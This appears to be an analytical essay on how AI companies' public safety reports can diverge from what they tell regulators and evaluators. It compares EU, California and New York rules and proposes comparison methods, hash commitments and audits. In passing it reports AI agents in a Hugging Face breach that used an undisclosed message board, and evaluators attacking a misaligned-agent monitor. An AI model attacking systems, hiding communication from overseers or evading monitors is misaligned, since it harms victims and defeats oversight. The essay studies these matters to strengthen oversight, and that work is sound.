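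Companies must also update the Model Report if they have reason to think their argument for acceptable risk no longer holds. Anthropic may have had to do this in April 2026, when it discovered that its biological filters had been off for many contractor conversations. If Anthropic told the AI Office before it told the public in August, the delay was a disclosure gap. Outsiders can't easily check whether it did, because companies submit these reports through a confidential channel described on the European Commission's website.

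The Code's rules on reporting incidents are broader than California's. Companies have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after learning that their model was involved, and two days if the incident seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure. An attack like the one on Hugging Face could well fall under the five-day rule. In California, it would probably have to be reported only if the agents had deceived their developer in the way SB 53 describes, since the attack is not known to have injured anyone or caused damage on a catastrophic scale.

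### What European officials learn from evaluators

Under the Code, a company must have independent external evaluators test a model unless the model qualifies as similarly safe or the company searched early and couldn't find anyone suitable. The evaluators must reach their conclusions free of the company's control. The Code suggests that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. METR had access to Claude Opus 5.5 for half that time. Anthropic didn't necessarily breach the Code, because the figure is an example and METR did only part of the testing.

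The company must include any available reports from these evaluators in its Model Report, as long as this respects existing confidentiality obligations and lets the evaluators keep control over publishing their findings. The AI Office could then compare an evaluator's findings with the company's own account, which would help it notice if the company had softened them in its system card. But the comparison won't help much if the evaluator has written only a short summary that the company has already edited.

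The AI Office also accepts anonymous reports. According to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), the office's whistleblower tool is open to employees, contractors and others with a professional connection to a model provider. This might well include an evaluator's staff. Ordinary members of the public can't use the separate complaints tool to report a developer for breaking its duties on general-purpose models. Companies that build products on someone else's model have their own channel for such complaints.

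### Europe's first requests

The AI Office could enforce these duties from 2 August 2026. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them, Borak (2026) reported two days later in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

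Most of the requests seem to have concerned copyright and training data. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* says that a separate set dealt with security, monitoring and independent evaluations, and that the Commission did not name the recipients. These requests covered what access companies had given evaluators and how they had followed up, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests*. The AI Office could check the companies' private answers against what METR and others have published about their access, which the companies don't fully control.

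Companies risk a fine if they give the Commission incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If the answers aren't sufficient, the Commission can evaluate a model itself. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* describes a regulation, in force since 10 August, that sets out how the Commission chooses independent experts and gets access to a model. These experts would be external evaluators who don't need the company's invitation.

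Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million, so even a small chance of detection is expensive. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, said in September that the Commission could also restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. No developer is yet known to have received a fine or a recall order under these rules.

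### New York from January

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that this version imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Legislators replaced much of the text with California's but kept several provisions of their own, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026.

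According to the law firm Davis Polk, from January developers will have to file disclosures with the state, publish detailed documents on how they manage risk, and report safety incidents. They will have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with California's usual 15 days. The 72-hour deadline comes from The Machine Herald's *New York Finalizes the RAISE Act* (2026), an AI-written article, but Hochul's office gave the same deadline when she signed the first version. Her office also announced maximum penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

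The failed filter test would probably be treated much the same way in New York as in California. New York adopted some of California's key definitions, so a test in which nobody came to harm is unlikely to count as an incident, however short the deadline. The main difference is that New York has a dedicated regulator, a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which can make rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The department is used to demanding confidential records from banks and insurers, and the new office might ask for more than California does. The law isn't yet in force.

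| | California | European Union | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the public gets | A framework and a report on each new model | A summary of the Model Report, where necessary | Detailed documents on risk management |
| What officials get | Summaries of risks from internal use; incident reports | The full Model Report; incident reports | Filed disclosures; incident reports |
| Who could compare the accounts | The attorney general, after obtaining company records | The AI Office | The new office, if it can obtain company records |
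| Whether they must compare them | No | Not under the Code | Depends partly on future rules |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

### Federal attempts to override the states

The Trump administration has tried to stop states from regulating AI, but Congress has passed no law that overrides these state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists the main attempts. An executive order of December 2025 created a task force in the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. In March 2026 the White House proposed a "minimally burdensome national standard", and in July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a policy statement that existing federal rules already override some state laws. The Electronic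 Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the commission can cancel state laws on their own.

Political pressure can work without any such power. In February, the White House told a Utah senator that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill that would have required public safety plans and incident reports. The bill had passed a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

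The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July, was the most direct threat to SB 53 and the RAISE Act. It would have barred states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers in third-party auditing, risk transparency and incident reporting. The last two are the main subjects of both laws. On 19 November one of the bill's sponsors, Lori Trahan, published a summary of a revised version that would let states keep laws more protective than the federal one. The full revised text wasn't available at the end of November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, which probably makes the revised version more likely.

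Industry groups still want uniform rules. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, who leads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, argued in December that differing state laws impose particularly heavy costs on small businesses. This argument is weaker for SB 53 than for most AI laws, because SB 53's main duties fall only on companies with revenue above $500 million.

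### Arguments over two-tier reporting

Some of what officials need to know would be dangerous to publish. An official judging a company's biological filters would want to know exactly how the testers beat them, but a terrorist could use the same details. If a law required only one report, open to everyone, that report would have to leave them out. Companies might also be more candid in a confidential report. Based on Farrell and Gibbons's model, a company that gains a lot from public trust may tell the truth only to an audience that won't repeat it.

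*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) defends SB 53 as a way to gather evidence while policymakers are still unsure what to require. It argues that companies know most about the technology and should design their own safety practices, while the government checks what they say. It accepts that California needs stronger evaluation and must make sure it hears enough about serious incidents. Members of the group behind the report have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI and the Office of Emergency Services, so some of them now have a stake in how the law works.

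I think "verify" is too generous a word for SB 53 as it stands, because California receives no private report on a released model to compare with the public one. Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote the law, had included third-party audits in an earlier bill that the governor vetoed, but SB 53 doesn't require them. He predicted that they could return under the next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues more broadly that transparency alone is insufficient. A company can accurately describe a weak safeguard and still release the model, though SB 53 does hold it to the commitments in its own framework.

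A two-tier system also works only if officials read what they receive. In Europe, some sponsors of drug trials filed incomplete results documents, and apparently nobody checked them, even though they were public. If an AI regulator overlooks something in a confidential file, no outsider can point it out. The public may trust a company more because it has filed a full report, without knowing whether anyone has examined it.

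Confidentiality also prevents the kind of research that exposed the problem in medicine. Turner and his colleagues obtained many of the FDA's reviews through freedom-of-information requests. California exempts incident reports, internal-use summaries and covered employees' reports from its public records law, and sets no date for their release. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must report each year on the incidents it has reviewed, but only in anonymised, aggregated form. Researchers may learn how many incidents there were but won't be able to match one to a company's system card.

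## How to detect a gap and close it

European officials can hold both an AI company's full report and its public summary, but the EU's Code doesn't require them to compare the two. An external evaluator with access to both could compare them and publish the result without revealing secrets, because the result would be mainly a set of counts.

### Matching public claims with private evidence

The evaluator first goes through the company's system card, risk report and launch announcement and lists every safety claim that private evidence could confirm or contradict. The list would include a claim like "the filters blocked 99% of attempts" but not "we take safety seriously." If there are hundreds of claims, the evaluator can draw a random sample. It should settle the list before opening the private files, much as drug companies register a trial's main outcome in advance. Otherwise it may choose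 claims it already suspects.

It then looks for private evidence on each claim, such as a test result, an answer on an assurance checklist or a transcript. If it finds none, it records the claim as unchecked. AI models can help search a large archive, but a person should read what they find. After the Hugging Face investigation, Ryan Greenblatt wrote that the AI agents' analysis was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, according to Mother Jones.

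Two people then independently code each pair of passages for whether there is a gap, which of the four kinds it is, whether it makes the public account more or less favourable, and whether it is material. The researchers who coded ExxonMobil's documents knew which ones were advertisements, which may have influenced them. For contradictions and softer wording, an evaluator can avoid this by labelling the passages A and B and asking the coders which makes the model sound riskier. That doesn't work for an omission, because one of the passages is blank. At least one coder should come from outside the team that deals with the company, since METR has admitted that its wish to keep companies cooperative affected some of its judgment calls.

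Finally, the evaluator publishes the number of claims, how many it could check, the gaps by kind and direction, and how often the coders agreed.

A comparison that starts from public claims will miss subjects the company never raises in public. The evaluator therefore also needs to list the important facts in the private files and check whether each is public. Turner and colleagues took this approach when they started from the FDA's list of antidepressant trials. OpenAI's first post left out the message board its agents used, so only this second check would have found it. METR's four redaction tests would also have missed it, because they cover only passages cut from an existing document.

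The work is slow. If each claim takes half a day of searching for evidence and an hour from each coder, 40 claims take about 20 working days of searching and 10 of coding. METR had ten business days for its whole evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, so an evaluator would probably have to make the comparison after a model's release.

### Forty claims and twelve gaps

Suppose an evaluator checks 40 claims by an imaginary company and finds these 12 gaps:

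| Kind of gap | Public account more favourable | Public account less favourable |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 5 | 1 |
| Softer wording | 3 | 0 |
| Contradiction | 1 | 1 |
| Delay | 1 | 0 |
| All gaps | 10 | 2 |
| Material gaps, included above | 3 | 1 |

A *sign test* measures how surprising this split would be if each gap were equally likely to go either way. Twelve gaps can fall in 4,096 equally likely patterns. Ten or more gaps are flattering in 79 of these (66 with ten, 12 with eleven and one with twelve), or 1.9%. Ten or more unflattering gaps would have been just as surprising, so a two-sided test doubles the figure to 3.9%, or *p* ≈ 0.04. The two-sided test is appropriate because the evaluator should be open to finding that a company's public account is too pessimistic.

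The 28 claims without a gap don't affect the test, but readers need to know how many there were, because a company with the same 12 gaps in 400 claims would get the same *p*-value even though its public account was far more accurate.

The test also can't detect a pattern in the four material gaps, which matter most. Even if all four had flattered the company, *p* would be 0.125. It takes at least six gaps, all in the same direction, to get below the usual cut-off of 0.05. An evaluator should therefore describe the material gaps in words if it can.

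A result above the cut-off wouldn't show that the company's gaps are unbiased either. Even if each gap had a 75% chance of flattering the company, an evaluator who found 12 gaps would see ten or more flattering ones only about 39% of the time.

### What breaks the inference

The result in the example is fragile. If the coders had judged one flattering gap to run in the opposite direction, the split would be nine to three and *p* would rise to 0.15.

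The test also assumes the gaps are independent, but companies often repeat a mistake, as Anthropic did with its staff survey on Opus 4.6. If four of the ten flattering gaps in the example came from one such error, the evaluator should count them as one. That leaves seven flattering gaps and two unflattering ones, with a *p*-value of 0.18.

It may also be wrong to assume that gaps are equally likely to make a company look better or worse. A safety team spends most of its time on problems, so its files contain more bad news than good. If 80% of the private facts were unfavourable, about 80% of the omissions would make the company look better even if it chose them at random. It would then have a 56% chance of at least ten such gaps out of twelve.

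The second pass can correct for this by comparing the share of each type of fact that the company published. Suppose the private files contain 80 unfavourable facts and 20 favourable ones. If the company published 60 of the unfavourable facts and 15 of the favourable ones, it would have published 75% of each. If it published 40 and 18, the rates would be 50% and 90%, and the difference would be hard to excuse. The evidence on antidepressants was so strong partly because it compared publication rates in this way.

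A more serious problem is that the company usually chooses which private evidence to show. In the example, it could withhold the evidence behind six of the ten flattering gaps. The evaluator would then find four flattering gaps and two unflattering ones, and *p* would be 0.69. Because this selection favours the company, a strong pattern that remains despite it is more convincing than the *p*-value implies, and a balanced result is only weak evidence that the company's public statements aren't slanted.

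An evaluator can reduce the problem by choosing claims at random, asking for the evidence behind each, and counting refusals. Random sampling exposed the gaps in METR's first data on the Hugging Face attack. Transluce has obtained the right to report refusals in its pilot at OpenAI, and it will publish what access it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions.

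A company with a veto can also make a whole comparison disappear, so the evaluator should announce each one before starting it.

### The auditor's duty to read the rest

Financial auditors already make a limited comparison of this kind. Listed American companies publish their audited accounts in an annual report, alongside management's commentary. An auditing standard, AS 2710, requires the auditor to read the commentary and consider whether it materially conflicts with the accounts. If the accounts show a 20% fall in profit but the chief executive's letter reports a rise, the auditor asks the company to correct the letter. If the company refuses, the auditor can describe the conflict in its own report, forbid the company to use that report, or resign.

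AS 2710 doesn't require auditors to test whether the commentary is true, and it doesn't cover press releases or calls with analysts. The international standard, ISA 720, goes further by requiring auditors to compare the commentary with what they learned during the audit and to state in their report whether they found an uncorrected material misstatement.

An AI evaluator with a similar duty would read the system card and launch announcement before approving the use of its findings. METR would then have had grounds to question Anthropic's announcement of Claude Opus 5.5, which could easily give the impression that METR had assessed the model's alignment. The duty would take perhaps a few days' reading for each model and would be best at catching softer wording and contradictions. A company could get around it by making the flattering statement later, or in an interview that the duty didn't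 cover.

### Letters that companies must answer

By law, the SEC's staff must review each listed company's filings at least once every three years, and they may also read its website, press releases and remarks to analysts. If they find something unclear or inconsistent, they send a *comment letter*, and the company replies in writing. The SEC publishes the exchange no sooner than 20 business days after the review ends, though companies can ask it to keep sensitive passages confidential.

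In September 2021, SEC staff published a sample letter on climate change, in which they asked companies why their social responsibility reports contained fuller climate disclosures than their SEC filings. The staff don't accuse a company of anything by sending a comment letter like this, but the company has to explain the difference on the record, where investors and journalists can later read it.

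The EU's AI Office could send similar letters, since it will have both the full reports and the public summaries. It could ask the company in the earlier example, whose biological filters failed 12 of 100 tests, why its public summary says they "performed well". That question might take an afternoon to write. If the company replied that it considered the difference immaterial, and the office published the reply, outsiders could judge it for themselves. A review every three years would be much too slow for AI.

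Anthropic became a listed company in November, so the SEC's staff can now ask why it describes some risks differently to investors than in its safety reports. But they would be interested mainly in what matters to investors.

### Proving that nobody changed the private report

A later comparison is unreliable if the company can secretly edit the private account first. A *cryptographic hash* can reveal such edits by turning a file of any length into a short string of characters. SHA-256, a common version, produces 64 characters. Changing one comma in the file produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to create a second file with the same string.

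A company could publish the hash of its full private report on the day it releases a model. If it later gave the report to a court or regulator, anyone with the file could recalculate the hash and confirm that the company hadn't altered the report since that day. This is called a *commitment* because it ties the company to a text without revealing it.

A plain hash could leak a redacted fact. Suppose the private and public reports differ only in one hidden percentage. An outsider could insert each whole number from 0 to 100 into the public text, hash each version and see which one matches the published hash. The company can prevent this by adding a long random number, called a salt, to the file before hashing it. Nobody can test guesses without the salt, which the company keeps secret until it hands over the report.

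A hash commitment proves that a text existed by a given date, but not that the text was true or complete. A company could publish the hash of a false report, or publish hashes of several versions and later reveal the one that suits it. It could also refuse to reveal the text at all. The rules would have to allow only one hash per report and specify when, or under what circumstances, the company must reveal the text to someone. The evaluator should also confirm that the hash matches the copy it read.

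Publishing hashes takes almost no effort. If companies published hashes of the unredacted information that California's SB 53 makes them keep, officials could check that the companies had kept the original text.

Commitments would also work for test thresholds. If OpenAI had published a salted hash of its pre-registered thresholds for biological risk before testing gpt-oss, it could have kept them secret and later proved that it hadn't changed them after seeing the results.

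### Proposals for AI companies

Most proposals for AI would give outsiders more information, which they need before they can compare what companies tell different audiences. METR published *What should companies share about risks from frontier AI models?* on 27 June 2025 and a proposal for investigating incidents on 28 July 2026. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes audits of whole companies. Evaluators have also drafted standards for their own independence, and Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let *embedded evaluators* work inside the companies.

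| Proposal | Gaps it could catch | Main cost | How a company could defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's 2025 list | Omissions, including about unreleased models | Possible leaks to competitors | Avoid looking for the risks it would have to report |
| Incident investigations | Omissions and contradictions about an incident | Weeks or months of work | Decide that an incident isn't serious, or limit the dates |
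| Frontier AI auditing | All four kinds | Skilled auditors and repeated, deep access | Steer auditors towards its best-behaved systems |
| Independence standards | None directly, but they make softened findings less likely | Evaluators who insist on them may lose access | Choose an evaluator who doesn't insist |
| Embedded evaluators | All four kinds, if the scope is wide enough | Months of staff time and a greater risk of leaks | Narrow the scope or withhold the evidence |

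METR's 2025 list was a preliminary note that METR considered below its usual publication standard. According to PulseAugur's *METR proposes greater transparency in frontier AI model development and risks*, an AI-written summary, METR wanted companies to share more about their training and the models they use only internally. METR suggested that some of this could go to governments, researchers or trusted intermediaries instead of the public.

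If companies shared different amounts with different audiences, some disclosure gaps would be deliberate. That could still be an improvement, because a missing item would be easier to notice if everyone knew in advance what each audience should receive. METR also recognised that companies might avoid discovering risks they would have to disclose. Spot checks by outsiders would help, but a list of what to share doesn't provide them.

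The 2026 proposal covers the response to incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wanted companies to record all such incidents and have independent researchers lead or closely review investigations of the worst ones. Investigators would be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. They would also judge whether the company's planned fixes dealt with the cause.

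That is much more than METR obtained for the Hugging Face investigation. METR accepted that a narrower investigation could establish basic facts sooner. This is a sensible compromise if a fuller investigation follows, but a company could treat the narrower one as final. Companies would also keep the incident log and help decide which incidents were serious, so outsiders would need to check a random sample of those classed as minor.

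### Auditing the whole company

Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing as rigorous outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, using deep access to non-public information. Such an audit comes closest to the comparison described above, because auditors would check a company's claims against its internal records. They would also assess its practices against its own policies, the law and industry standards. The public could receive a redacted report, while the company's board and sometimes regulators received the full one.

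The proposal has four "AI Assurance Levels", which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. At the first level, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues called this the peak of current practice and considered METR's review of Anthropic's pilot sabotage report one of the first examples. The second level, their near-term goal for leading developers, requires more internal access and less reliance on the company's statements. METR's work at Anthropic since the summer is probably closer to this level. Auditors could rule out material deception by the company only at the fourth level. Brundage and colleagues thought the top two levels weren't yet technically or organisationally possible, so a good audit today can't show that a company isn't deceiving its auditor.

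Brundage and colleagues warn about "abstraction errors," in which an audit can correctly describe one model but give a misleading impression of the company. For example, auditors might examine a well-protected public model while a more dangerous version runs internally with fewer restrictions, or they might check a filter that the company later loosens. In both cases, the public and private accounts of the audited system could match perfectly, so comparing them would not reveal the problem. Brundage and colleagues therefore want audit findings to expire when their assumptions no longer hold.

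They also suggest that auditors examine how a company uses its computing hardware. Suppose the hardware ran for 100 million chip-hours in three months, but the training, testing and customer use that the company describes account for only 90 million. The other 10 million might be idle time, poor record-keeping or an undisclosed training run. This check could reveal information that the company withheld from both evaluators and the public, which comparing what it told each of them can't do. However, it requires reliable hardware records.

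Several of the coauthors work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which might carry out such audits, so their employers could benefit from the proposal. But it would also require auditors to disclose their financial relationships and wait before moving between jobs at auditors and AI companies. A separate body, modelled on the regulator that oversees American financial auditors, could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

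### What independence requires

Outside evaluators have started to set standards for their own work. One standard, AEF-1, covers the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluations, and METR staff contributed to it, according to METR's *November 2025 progress report*. Transluce will use it to document the conditions of its work at OpenAI. In September 2026, evaluators published minimum conditions in an open letter that more than 200 researchers signed. The evaluators asked for control over their findings, broad access and protection from retaliation, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*.

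Anthropic's first choice of embedded evaluator, Faculty, shows how hard these conditions can be to meet. Faculty is an AI business owned by the consulting company Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. Evaluators had argued in an open letter that nobody who does other significant business with an AI company should assess it from inside. Faculty appears to fail that test. It may still do honest work, but an unfavourable report could harm Accenture's valuable partnership with Anthropic.

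Goodfire's position at OpenAI is also awkward. OpenAI considered buying it for more than $5 billion and Goodfire turned the idea down, according to thezvi, citing The Information. The refusal is some evidence that Goodfire wants to remain independent. But its work at OpenAI is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use the findings to improve safety, so it resembles consulting more than auditing.

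Independence standards don't protect the employees evaluators need to interview. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* reports that Tomek Korbak was the technical contact for METR's Hugging Face investigation before OpenAI fired him. Mikita Balesni says OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. OpenAI says the three researchers it dismissed had broken its policies more than once and that the mishandling of information went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. An evaluator can't resolve that dispute, but it can ask for several contacts so it doesn't depend on one employee.

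### Embedded evaluators so far

Anthropic promised evaluators access similar to an employee's, and Sam Altman made the same promise for OpenAI on 12 September 2026. Later that month, both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence along with Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia. They pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports. The one-page accord doesn't specify how such reviews should work. President Trump called it "morally binding", which gives evaluators no way to enforce it.

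Anthropic's and OpenAI's public positions on publishing evaluators' findings seem to have differed from their private ones for a while. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon agreed that they should have editorial independence. But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October both companies were privately seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies worried that evaluators might take trade secrets to competitors. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have moved on.

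Anthropic told Reuters that this description didn't fit all its discussions, and that evaluators it had already worked with now controlled their own conclusions and what they published, but that it still reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text and said evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. The sources were anonymous, and negotiators often open with demands they later drop. If the sources' account is right, this disclosure gap about the rules for evaluators made both companies look more open than they were.

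Anthropic's promise has already produced more than OpenAI's, notably METR's November assessment of AI acceleration at Anthropic. METR has also tested companies' claims directly in narrower projects. In October, it reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal system for detecting misaligned agents and had found several new weaknesses. These weaknesses don't disprove OpenAI's claim that its current monitoring would have raised the alarm before the Hugging Face breach, but they are a good reason to test that claim independently.

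OpenAI's November agreements are more limited. METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far, and can set its own priorities within that run. OpenAI acknowledged that this was less than METR had proposed. Transluce has six weeks from early December, and a longer assessment of about eight weeks is planned for early 2027. OpenAI can reject individual Transluce staff members, but Transluce can take disputes to the board committee that will receive its full findings.

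Apollo Research and OpenAI are in a public dispute over Apollo's access. In early December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said that OpenAI wasn't giving evaluators what it had promised, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026). Meinke said OpenAI was limiting the assessment to one part of a model's training. Apollo had also planned to examine internal use and safety testing. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access OpenAI planned to give, and that Apollo could ask for more. He also objected to an attempt to influence decisions while talks continued.

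Neither side has named a specific request that OpenAI refused, so outsiders can't tell who is right. Nightingale, an AI safety nonprofit, considers the access insufficient and thinks Apollo will probably have to report that it couldn't reach a conclusion. Still, Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work publicly seems useful. Under the terms METR had for GPT-4, an evaluator might have had to accept a narrower scope without telling anyone.

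None of the four published assignments is to compare OpenAI's private records with its public statements. Thezvi made a related complaint, that nobody would check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Transluce comes closest, because it will see internal evaluations and safety documents that it could compare with the system cards of released models. If OpenAI considered the results non-public information, Transluce would need its agreement to publish even the number of gaps it found. But a sentence reporting, for example, 12 gaps in 40 claims, ten of them flattering to OpenAI, wouldn't help a competitor build a model or a criminal defeat a safeguard, so OpenAI would struggle to justify removing it on either ground.
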